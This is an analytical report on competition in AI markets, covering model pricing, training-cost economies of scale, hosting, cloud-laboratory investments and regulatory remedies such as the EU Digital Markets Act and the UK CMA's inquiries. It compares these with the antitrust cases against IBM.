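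Open-weight models look much stronger when tokens are counted instead of money. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In a week around the start of June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1 per cent of its tokens for which the model was named, according to Tunguz (2026). Such models cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones, in figures that NeuronFeed reports. At that ratio, 69 per cent of tokens would bring in about 43 per cent of spending:

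69 ÷ (69 + 31 × 3) = 0.43

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the company's annual revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Even if OpenRouter kept only 5 per cent of what customers spent through it, their spending would total $2.8 billion a year, about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenRouter's customers are probably quicker than most to try a cheaper model, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch. The token figures are also poor evidence of concentration among hosts, because they show which models customers used, not which companies ran them.

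### Why large sellers have lower costs

A laboratory pays for training once, however many customers it later serves. If training costs F, each request costs c to answer and the laboratory answers Q requests, its average cost per request is:

average cost = F ÷ Q + c

Suppose two laboratories each spend $1 billion on training and 1 cent on each request. The larger lab answers 100 billion requests before its model goes out of date, so training adds 1 cent to each request and the average cost is 2 cents. The smaller lab answers 10 billion, so training adds 10 cents and the average cost is 11 cents. At a price of 5 cents, the larger lab earns 3 cents per request and the smaller loses 6, even though their technology is equally good.

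Growth in demand can shrink this advantage. If both laboratories answered ten times as many requests, their costs would fall to 1.1 and 2 cents per request, and a small improvement in quality might make up the difference. But if the next model cost $10 billion to train, the gap would return to 9 cents. Spending on models is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

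Fixed costs are already larger than the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving and $9.7 billion on research computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an article on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all compute and infrastructure came to 55 per cent of revenue, which would leave about $6.6 billion for research. The two research figures may cover different things, but on either one, research cost more than twice as much as serving.

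In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra warn that high fixed costs could make the market a natural monopoly, meaning one that a single firm can supply more cheaply than several. They also consider tipping, in which a firm's lead helps it get further ahead until it has most of the sales. For example, the leader can spend its extra revenue on a more expensive training run, and the better model then attracts more customers. AI that does AI research could strengthen this effect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on its models helping to build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if that fails.

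But the market they described in 2024 had moved the other way. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, recalled that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The ranking converts a gap of d points into the chance that users will prefer the higher model's answer:

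P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it only a 55.3 per cent chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra thought competition on price was close to the Bertrand model, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit.

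Such prices cannot last if each seller has to train its own model. In the example above, a price of 1 cent would cover the cost of a request but none of the $1 billion. Some laboratories would have to leave the market, find outside money or offer something customers could not get elsewhere. There could therefore be fewer sellers later, despite the fierce competition in 2024.

### Economies of scale in hosting

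A company that hosts open-weight models doesn't pay to train them, so its average cost in the example could be close to 1 cent. It still gains from scale. Its accelerators have to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but one read can produce the next token for many customers at once, so the cost per customer falls as more requests arrive together.

K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, needs at least eight servers with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed. At $3 an hour per GPU, the 64 GPUs cost $192 an hour. If they can produce 200 million tokens an hour when busy, a million tokens cost 96 cents. A host with a tenth of that traffic still needs all 64 GPUs, so it pays $9.60 per million tokens.

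This advantage runs out much sooner than the advantage in training. A host that fills one group of 64 GPUs saves little on each token by filling a second, although a larger host can keep less spare capacity for busy periods. Renting the first group for a year costs about $1.7 million, which many technology companies can easily afford but a small business cannot, so hosting should support far more sellers than training does. Smaller models make it even cheaper to start hosting. In October 2026 Meta published one that runs on two desktop computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*.

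Access to accelerators could still concentrate both markets. When GPUs are scarce, a company that has reserved them can accept new customers, while competitors without them have to turn customers away, even if they have good software and could run models at low cost.

### How easily customers can change models

Changing models is much easier than replacing IBM's machines was. Many services accept requests in similar formats, so a developer may only have to change an address and the model's name, then test the results. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon sells more than a hundred models through one service, Bedrock. Testing can take a while, especially for software agents that carry out long tasks, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions.

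Many businesses already use more than one model. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 per cent must have used both.

Most contracts also commit customers to little. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid according to use, and many customers could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years, much as cloud providers do. In June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which was less than its revenue for one quarter.

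Customers can also leave a closed-model laboratory by switching to an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that even those small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed by a year or less. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold prices down without winning much of the market. If a host offers similar quality for a third of the price, a laboratory risks losing any customer who finds that quality good enough.

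The limit is weaker for harder work. In July 2026 Anthropic earned more from tokens than any competitor, although its tokens cost more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Customers evidently thought the better quality was worth the higher price. The limit also depends on companies continuing to give good models away. Meta earns nothing directly from its open model, Patience notes, so it could stop without losing any sales. Hosts could keep running the models already published, but these would become less competitive as closed models improved.

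### Do falling prices show competition?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

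Falling prices alone don't show that a market is competitive. The cost of mainframe capacity fell at least 26-fold between 1972 and 1996, or about 13 per cent a year, and IBM still sold most of the largest machines. A monopolist whose costs fall will usually pass on part of the saving, because a lower price brings in more business.

Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6.8 times the cost of serving customers. Giving up that whole margin could have lowered its prices 6.8-fold, but only once. Prices that fall 13-fold year after year must therefore mostly reflect lower costs, from better chips and more efficient models, rather than shrinking margins.

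Competition affects how much of the saving customers receive, and the evidence on competition is less favourable. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300 per cent in a year while its serving costs rose by 135 per cent, so those costs fell from about 88 per cent of revenue to 15 per cent. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described prices that barely covered serving costs, but two years later this was no longer true of Anthropic.

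Some of the improvement probably came from Anthropic using more of the capacity it had already reserved, and some from customers choosing newer, more valuable models. The margin also has to pay for research. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter, so Anthropic was not making monopoly profits overall. Its accounts are consistent with a market in which a few sellers with different products charge enough to recover their fixed costs. The change of leader since 2023 is better evidence of competition than the fall in prices.

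### Ties between cloud companies and laboratories

AI laboratories need more money and compute than most start-ups can obtain, and the largest cloud companies have supplied both. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

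The cloud companies received shares in the laboratories and, in some cases, part of their revenue, exclusive rights or a say in their decisions. The laboratories received discounted computing, but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending and think it may reduce the cloud company's potential losses. Nvidia's investments in its customers have a similar effect.

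The staff were concerned that a cloud company might limit other laboratories' access to computing, and that the contracts made it harder for a laboratory to switch cloud providers or use several. A cloud company could also see its partner's technology and customer figures while developing competing models. But the report does not assess whether any of this was illegal, and most of its evidence dates from before October 2024. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

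The most important exclusive arrangement has since loosened. OpenAI previously had to run the models it sold to developers on Microsoft's cloud, with few exceptions. Under new terms agreed in 2026, it can sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one (OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). OpenAI's models became available on Amazon's Bedrock within months, and on Google's cloud in October, according to Fried's *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026).

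In February 2026 Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, index.vn reports. Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

Anthropic has spread its spending commitments among several suppliers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it has promised a minimum of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. According to Zinner's account of the original filing, these contracts run into the 2030s, and Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaks the terms. A separate agreement with SpaceX's AI business could cost $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice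 from early 2027.

Google and Amazon bought about $15 billion of Anthropic's shares under agreements signed in spring 2026 and offered up to $35 billion more. Some of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's arrives in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Anthropic is due to spend several times more with the two companies than they have promised to invest, so most of that money will have to come from its customers and other investors. Circular spending fairly describes the early partnerships but explains only a small part of these commitments.

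### Are these ties like a merger?

Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic have so far given them much less control than a merger would. Google's new shares carry no votes, and the agreements limit Google to 14.99 per cent of the company and Amazon to 12 per cent, although each investor can waive its limit.

Google's stake in Anthropic still affects its incentives, because Google also sells Gemini. Suppose Google raises Gemini's price and loses 100 customers, each worth $100 in profit. If they spread among the other sellers in line with Menlo's 2025 shares, 40 would go to Anthropic. If Anthropic earned the same profit on them, Google would recover $4,000 of its $10,000 loss if it owned all of Anthropic, and $600 if it owned 15 per cent. The stake therefore slightly reduces Google's loss from a price rise, and a merger would reduce it much more.

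Shared investors may matter more, because Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each would see both its investments hurt by a price war between the two laboratories. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing, and lower model prices could increase demand for it. There is no sign that either investor has tried to discourage the laboratories from competing.

The ties resemble even less IBM's 1931 agreement with Remington Rand, in which each company promised not to seek card orders from the other's customers. Google and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and Amazon offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Exclusive distribution can keep a product off competing clouds, but it does not stop the laboratories from pursuing each other's customers.

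The investments have probably increased competition overall so far. Anthropic was far smaller than OpenAI when Amazon and Google first backed it, and it later passed OpenAI in revenue. Other investors have supplied most of the money Anthropic has raised, so it might have managed without the cloud companies' funding, but it would still have needed accelerators. The benefit goes mainly to laboratories that cloud companies choose to support. A new laboratory without such a partner has to find compute in a market where Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

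The commitments could also lead to mergers later. Laboratories owe fixed payments for years, while most of their customers can leave quickly. If demand fell, a weaker laboratory might have to sell itself to a cloud company it could no longer pay. The FTC's staff noted that the early partnerships left open the possibility of a full takeover. The effect would depend on the buyer. At Menlo's 2025 market shares, a merger of Google and Anthropic would add 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 points to the HHI, far more than the 100 that triggers the US presumption of harm. If Amazon bought Anthropic instead, the HHI for models would hardly change, because Amazon sells few models of its own, but OpenAI would depend on a direct competitor for much of its computing.

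## Which remedies are being tried on AI computing and cloud, and how did similar ones fare against IBM?

Regulators have gone furthest in cloud services, where the EU and the UK both want to make it easier for customers to leave Amazon and Microsoft. On 8 December 2026 the EU brought the two companies' clouds under its strictest competition rules for digital companies. Regulators have also opened inquiries into AI chips and partnerships, but have imposed fewer binding rules on them. Most of these measures resemble ones tried against IBM.

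### Easier switching

Under the EU's Data Act, a cloud customer can leave with no more than two months' notice. The 1956 decree gave IBM's customers a similar right, with up to three months' notice after the first year. Cloud providers can now charge customers for switching only what it costs the provider, and from 12 January 2027 they cannot charge for it at all. They can still pass on the cost of transfers between two clouds that a customer uses side by side.

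Providers can also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In the earlier example, the company that reserved 1,000 accelerators for three years would still owe about $53 million after the first year, and its contract might make it pay much of that even if it left.

The ban on transfer fees, due in January, will save most departing customers little. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes that the ban deals with only part of a move, and that moving an application is still the hard part. At list prices, a company transferring 100 terabytes would save about $6,400, and the largest providers began waiving such fees in 2024. The Act also requires providers of specialised services, such as databases, to offer open interfaces that help customers move. That could matter more, because it affects the cost of rewriting software.

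The UK has relied on voluntary changes. In 2025 the CMA's inquiry recommended that its board consider investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should have strategic market status, a designation that lets the regulator impose binding rules on a firm. In March 2026 the board instead accepted commitments from both companies that Tech Policy Press describes as non-binding.

By October, AWS and Microsoft had connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). They also let customers and competitors request better links between services. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across several clouds, and to move systems between providers. It plans to check progress again in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services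 barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA may still open a full investigation.

Kip Meek, who chaired the UK inquiry, told The Stack that the voluntary approach was sensible, partly because it reduces the risk of unintended consequences. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that such commitments are hard to enforce.

IBM's history gives some support to both. IBM began pricing software separately without a court order, and an independent software industry then grew. But in 1995 it withdrew from its undertaking to the European Commission to disclose interfaces early. Voluntary changes are safer when they are hard to reverse. Once Amazon and Microsoft have built links between their data centres and Google's, they have little reason to disconnect them. But either company could restore a fee by changing its price list, unless the law forbids it.

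A ban on exit fees most resembles the 1936 ruling, which let customers buy cards elsewhere but left competitors without the presses and patents to make them. Competitors apparently entered the market on a substantial scale only after the 1956 decree opened up the presses and patents. In cloud services, compatible login systems and databases play a similar role to the presses, and regulators are still working on them.

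### Rules for designated firms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the first cloud services it covers. The European Commission has given them six months to comply, until June 2027 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). If they don't, they risk fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

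A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper partly by having at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud providers had avoided the designation because they sell mostly to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead relied on other evidence, as the law allows. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had led the market for nearly two decades, that proprietary features made switching difficult, and that the two firms' investments in AI were strengthening their position.

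According to Kirkwood, two of the DMA's obligations fit cloud services well. One bars a gatekeeper from restricting customers' ability to switch between software and services they reach through its platform. Regulators might use it to separate a provider's software from its cloud. The other requires continuous, real-time access to data. An insurer could use it to keep an up-to-date copy of its claims on a rival provider's cloud, so that it is ready to move.

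Few of the other obligations suit cloud services. The DMA's ban on tying, for example, covers ties between one large platform service and another, so it would not obviously apply to a database licence. The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, and it could change the obligations as a result.

The DMA resembles the 1956 decree more than the 1936 ruling. Both put a long list of duties on a named company without a finding that it had broken the law, and both make the company show that it has complied. But the government and IBM wrote the decree for IBM's business, down to how many presses it had to sell each year, while the DMA was written mainly with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The open inquiry may therefore matter more than the designation, because it could produce duties that fit cloud services as closely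 as the decree fitted card making.

*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google. Microsoft's objection may become stronger as Google gains on Amazon. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's worldwide market share was ten percentage points below Amazon's, after Google gained three points in a year and Amazon lost three. At that rate, Google would catch up in about 20 months, roughly a year after the rules start to apply to Amazon.

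There is still a good reason to regulate only the leaders. The 1956 decree imposed compulsory licences and sales on IBM but not on Remington Rand, because they were meant to help IBM's competitors. Google is now the strongest challenger to both designated firms, and imposing their duties on it might slow it down.

### Licence terms and tying

Microsoft's licence terms are the closest current equivalent to IBM's surcharge on government-made cards, and the UK may soon be able to regulate them. In March the CMA said it had seen no material progress on them. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, server software and databases. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products are open to others.

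A rule on software prices alone would be easy to avoid. In the earlier example, Microsoft rented out a server for $1,000 a month and charged its own customer $500 for software that it sold to Amazon for $600. If the CMA made Microsoft charge everyone $600 for the software, Microsoft could take $100 off the server for any customer who took both. That customer would still pay $1,500, and Amazon would still have to rent out its server for $900 to compete. The first decree against IBM dealt with this by banning discounts that had the same effect as the surcharge.

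The ban on IBM's surcharge brought in few new card makers, but a similar rule might work faster against Microsoft. Printers without presses or patent licences could not easily start making cards. Amazon and Google already have servers, data centres and customers who want Microsoft's software, so more of their disadvantage comes from the price difference.

The EU has dealt with a more ordinary tie. Microsoft included Teams, its program for meetings and messages, in its office software. Slack, a competitor, complained in July 2020, and in September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments to sell versions without Teams at a lower price. The size of the price cut matters. When IBM separated its software and services from its computers in 1969, it lowered its computer prices by only 3 per cent, which left customers little money to spend on other companies' products.

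The US FTC opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024 that reportedly covers its licence terms, cloud business and AI. Authorities in several countries have also asked Nvidia about its sales, allocation of scarce chips and partnerships. French investigators reportedly searched Nvidia's offices in 2023.

China went further in September 2025, when its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions barred Nvidia from forcing customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's networking equipment together, and so addressed much the same concern as the case against IBM's cards. But the announcement is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct, because it came during trade talks between China and the United States. The OECD found in late 2025 that its members had taken little enforcement action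 in AI computing, though some investigations were under way.

The 1936 ruling would not settle a case about the Ohio site where OpenAI can use almost no hardware except Nvidia's. The Clayton Act covers sales as well as leases, so selling its chips doesn't exempt Nvidia. However, since *Tampa Electric* in 1961, the Supreme Court has asked how much of the market an exclusive contract closes to competitors. IBM's condition applied to nearly all its customers, while Nvidia's covers one site, and AMD has its own contract with OpenAI. A court would be more likely to object if Nvidia put the same condition into many of its financing deals.

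### Mergers, partnerships and licence-and-hire deals

Merger law covers deals between companies that don't compete, though the HHI presumption doesn't apply to them. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The deal would have added almost nothing to the HHI, but the FTC was concerned that Nvidia could restrict competitors' access to designs they needed.

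Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face raises a similar concern, because developers use the platform to find models for every maker's chips. Regulators could allow the purchase on condition that Nvidia treats models for other chips equally. They would then have to monitor its compliance for years, as with any conduct remedy.

The 1911 merger would have been harder to challenge on these grounds, because makers of tabulating machines did not need anything that the clock and scale companies sold.

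A company can avoid much of this scrutiny by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying the start-up. Nvidia's deal with Groq took this form. The OECD warns that such deals, like partnerships, can extend market power while falling below the thresholds at which companies must notify a merger.

Merger law can reach some deals between large cloud companies and AI start-ups. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection, an AI start-up, together with a licence to its technology, as a merger, but approved it because it did not expect much harm to competition. The CMA also examined the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and decided that they did not qualify as mergers. That fits the limited control Amazon and Google have over Anthropic, but it means that exclusive distribution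 and spending commitments would have to be addressed under other parts of competition law.

The 1956 decree against IBM offers a more direct remedy for licence-and-hire deals. It restricted IBM's exclusive patent licences and long contracts with outside inventors. A modern version could let Nvidia hire a start-up's engineers and license its designs, provided the start-up could still license them to others. Groq's licence to Nvidia already meets that condition. But a licence may be worth little once the people who understand the technology have left, and that problem is harder to fix.

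### Separating cloud from models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI companies and also compete with some of them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud services from the models and applications that run on them. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, so a railroad could no longer favour its own coal over a competitor's.

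They prefer separation partly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can find out whether a cloud company owns a model developer, but to enforce equal treatment it has to compare prices, delivery dates and technical help for many customers. Their second choice is to require cloud providers to accept all customers at published, uniform prices. They would also consider requiring chip designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally while chips are scarce.

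The 1956 rule for IBM's service bureau falls between these proposals. It required IBM to run the bureau as a separate subsidiary and to offer independent bureaus equal terms. IBM still owned the subsidiary, so any extra money it paid for machines stayed in the group.

For example, a cloud provider might spend $1 to supply an hour of accelerator time and charge both its own model division and an independent laboratory $3 for it. Each needs one hour to do a job for a customer. If the division sells the job for $2, it records a loss of $1, but the provider overall makes $1. The laboratory pays the same rate for computing but would lose $1 if it matched the division's price.

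This advantage depends on spare capacity. If another customer would pay $3 for the hour, the group gives up $3 by using it itself, so it loses money by selling the job for $2. Equal prices therefore protect competitors better during a shortage, but the provider can still favour its own division by giving it the first chips to arrive. This is why the IBM rule covered all the terms of supply, not just the price.

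The effect of the service bureau rule is hard to measure, but the Bell System offers some evidence for full separation. Free patent licences had not opened telecommunications to outside firms, because Bell owned the local telephone companies and they kept buying from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Even Langlois (2024), a critic of such cases, points out in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that the local companies began buying equipment from others once they became independent in the 1980s.

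Separation in AI would have a serious drawback, however, because it would affect Google most. Google's TPU chips are the strongest alternative to Nvidia's, its cloud is gaining on Amazon's, and Gemini competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Gemini also guarantees a large customer for each new TPU. Narechania and Sitaraman allow for keeping chips and cloud together, but Google would still have to give up either its cloud or Gemini.

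A strict version of the railroad rule would also stop Amazon from running Anthropic's models while it owns Anthropic shares. Amazon's investment helped Anthropic grow into a competitor to OpenAI, so such a rule in 2023 might have left the market for models more concentrated. Equal-access duties would carry less of this risk and be easier to withdraw if they worked badly.

### Public compute

Governments can also provide computing themselves. In January 2024 the United States began a pilot of a national AI research resource, which gives researchers computing time and other support, some of it supplied by companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The OECD suggests that competition authorities should support public computing because it can help smaller developers overcome the scale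 advantages of larger ones.

The sums are small compared with the market. Twenty billion euros equals roughly three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the October 2026 rate. Anthropic alone has promised its three main cloud suppliers at least $276 billion. A public centre can give university researchers and start-ups access they would otherwise lack, but it can't do much to lower the price a large laboratory pays.

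The Census Bureau had more effect with $40,000, because it developed its own machines and let engineers such as Powers sell their inventions elsewhere. A public data centre full of Nvidia's chips competes with cloud providers but adds to Nvidia's sales. To have an effect like the Census Bureau's, a government would have to fund new chips or software and let the developers sell them to everyone.

Government card making was a narrower success. Federal agencies apparently saved money, but they made cards only for themselves, so other customers gained nothing directly. The cards also helped in court, as evidence that IBM's machines worked with cards IBM had not made. A public computing centre could help regulators in a similar way by publishing what it costs to run AI models on different chips, information that private buyers usually keep to themselves.

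Subsidies can also strengthen the leading companies. Narechania and Sitaraman note that the US CHIPS Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors, aiming for at least two large manufacturing clusters but with no guarantee that different companies would run them. They argue that officials should make competition one of the criteria for such grants, since a grant to a leading company may only extend its lead.

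### Is IBM a good model for AI policy?

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, cited the IBM case as a model in a May 2023 essay on AI. She warned that a few businesses controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups need, according to *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023). She argued that action against IBM and AT&T had opened their markets to new firms, and credited IBM's unbundling of software with "trillions of dollars of growth".

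IBM announced that it would unbundle before the government sued, so the lawsuit and its costs could not have forced the decision, though the threat of a case probably influenced it. This supports credible investigations more than long trials, and it gives no support to breaking up a company, which the government sought but never achieved.

Bove's other example, the breakup of AT&T, is stronger evidence for structural remedies. The 1982 settlement made AT&T give up 23 local telephone companies, and Bove cites a study that found a 19 per cent rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990, after a decade with little or no growth. Langlois attributes the change mostly to deregulation and new technology, such as microwave transmission. The breakup and these other factors probably all contributed, but new technology alone did not require the local companies to stop buying from their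 parent.

Langlois argues more generally that competition and new technology caused the changes that people credit to antitrust. In his view, Thomas Watson Jr. regarded the 1956 decree as a victory, since it did little harm to IBM's computer business and freed the company to move on from punched cards. He also thinks IBM would have unbundled its software anyway. System/360's common design had made it impractical for IBM to write all its customers' software, and makers of compatible equipment were selling to customers who used IBM's programs without paying for them.

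The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which published the paper, has long received funding from the industrialist Charles Koch and his foundations. Part of the paper's history of IBM comes from Fisher, McKie and Mancke, who had worked on IBM's defence. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, and Langlois also cites IBM engineers. One of them, Watts Humphrey, wrote that the 1956 decree was the "initial trigger" for unbundling, and that managers wanted to unbundle both for competitive reasons and to prevent a lawsuit. Humphrey's account gives antitrust a larger role than the paper's conclusion does.

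The argument is convincing for tabulating machines but much less so for cards, because other firms had almost half the card-making capacity within seven years of the decree. Watson may have been content to lose that business, but customers bought billions of cards in the meantime and could choose who made them.

Langlois also warns that remedies can weaken successful companies or push them in an unwanted direction. IBM could avoid sharing some of its technology under the 1956 decree by making parts for its own machines and not selling them separately. Similarly, if a rule applied only to chips that a company sells, Google would have a reason to keep its TPUs inside its own data centres. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying the rule to a service that the company will want to sell anyway, such as cloud computing.

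### Can regulators keep up?

The US government's first two cases against IBM took about four years each, and the third took thirteen. The EU reached its decision on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in just over a year.

| Action | Began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IBM case | March 1932 | Supreme Court ruling, April 1936 | 4 years |
| Second IBM case | January 1952 | Consent decree, January 1956 | 4 years |
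| Third IBM case | January 1969 | Government dropped it, January 1982 | 13 years |
| Microsoft Teams in the EU | Complaint, July 2020 | Commitments, September 2025 | 5 years |
| UK cloud inquiry | October 2023 | Voluntary changes, March 2026 | 2½ years |
| EU cloud designations | November 2025 | Decision, December 2026 | 1 year |

The EU saved time because it did not have to prove that Amazon or Microsoft had broken a rule. It may lose some of that time in court and in deciding what the obligations mean for cloud services. The 1956 decree was also slow to take effect, since IBM did not have to sell its surplus presses until 1963.

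The government had time to act against IBM because the market changed slowly. IBM's share of tabulating machines was 85.7 per cent in 1935 and about 90 per cent in 1952, so evidence about the market stayed useful for years. AI markets change much faster. OpenAI's share of business use halved in about 18 months, and a four-year case about accelerators would span two to four generations of chips. By the time a court ordered a company to share its model or drawings, customers might no longer want them.

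But slow cases are least useful in fast-changing markets, which also need them least. If the leading model developer can lose half its share in 18 months, competitors can catch up without a court's help. Microsoft has led in business software for decades, and developers have used CUDA through many generations of Nvidia's chips. A case about either could take four years and the company's position could still matter when the case ended.

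A provider can also lose market share while its existing customers remain stuck. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell three percentage points in a year, although very few of its existing customers seem to switch providers. A slow remedy could still help the customers who stay.

### Do the rules cover the next technology?

The 1956 decree covered computers only because the government and IBM agreed to include them, and that decision led to the leasing companies that competed with IBM in the 1960s.

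The Data Act is similarly broad. It applies to cloud services in general, so its switching rules also help a customer who rents accelerators from CoreWeave. But it doesn't address software that works only on Nvidia's chips, because it regulates the company that rents out the chips rather than the one that designs them.

The DMA covers AI services unevenly because its list of platform services includes cloud computing but has no separate entry for AI models or chips. A model bought through Amazon's cloud may fall under the new rules even though the same model bought directly from Anthropic does not. If customers switched from renting servers to buying tokens directly from AI laboratories, much of their spending would fall outside the designation. The Commission can add services and obligations, but only through further procedures.

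The proposed UK designation of Microsoft deals more deliberately with customers' move into AI. The CMA wants to check early on whether organisations can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in the software they already use. Microsoft's position resembles IBM's in the mid-1950s, when customers' card files gave IBM an advantage in selling them the 650 computer. A designation would last five years, so the CMA could act while businesses are still choosing their AI tools, whereas the 1956 decree came after IBM had overtaken Univac.
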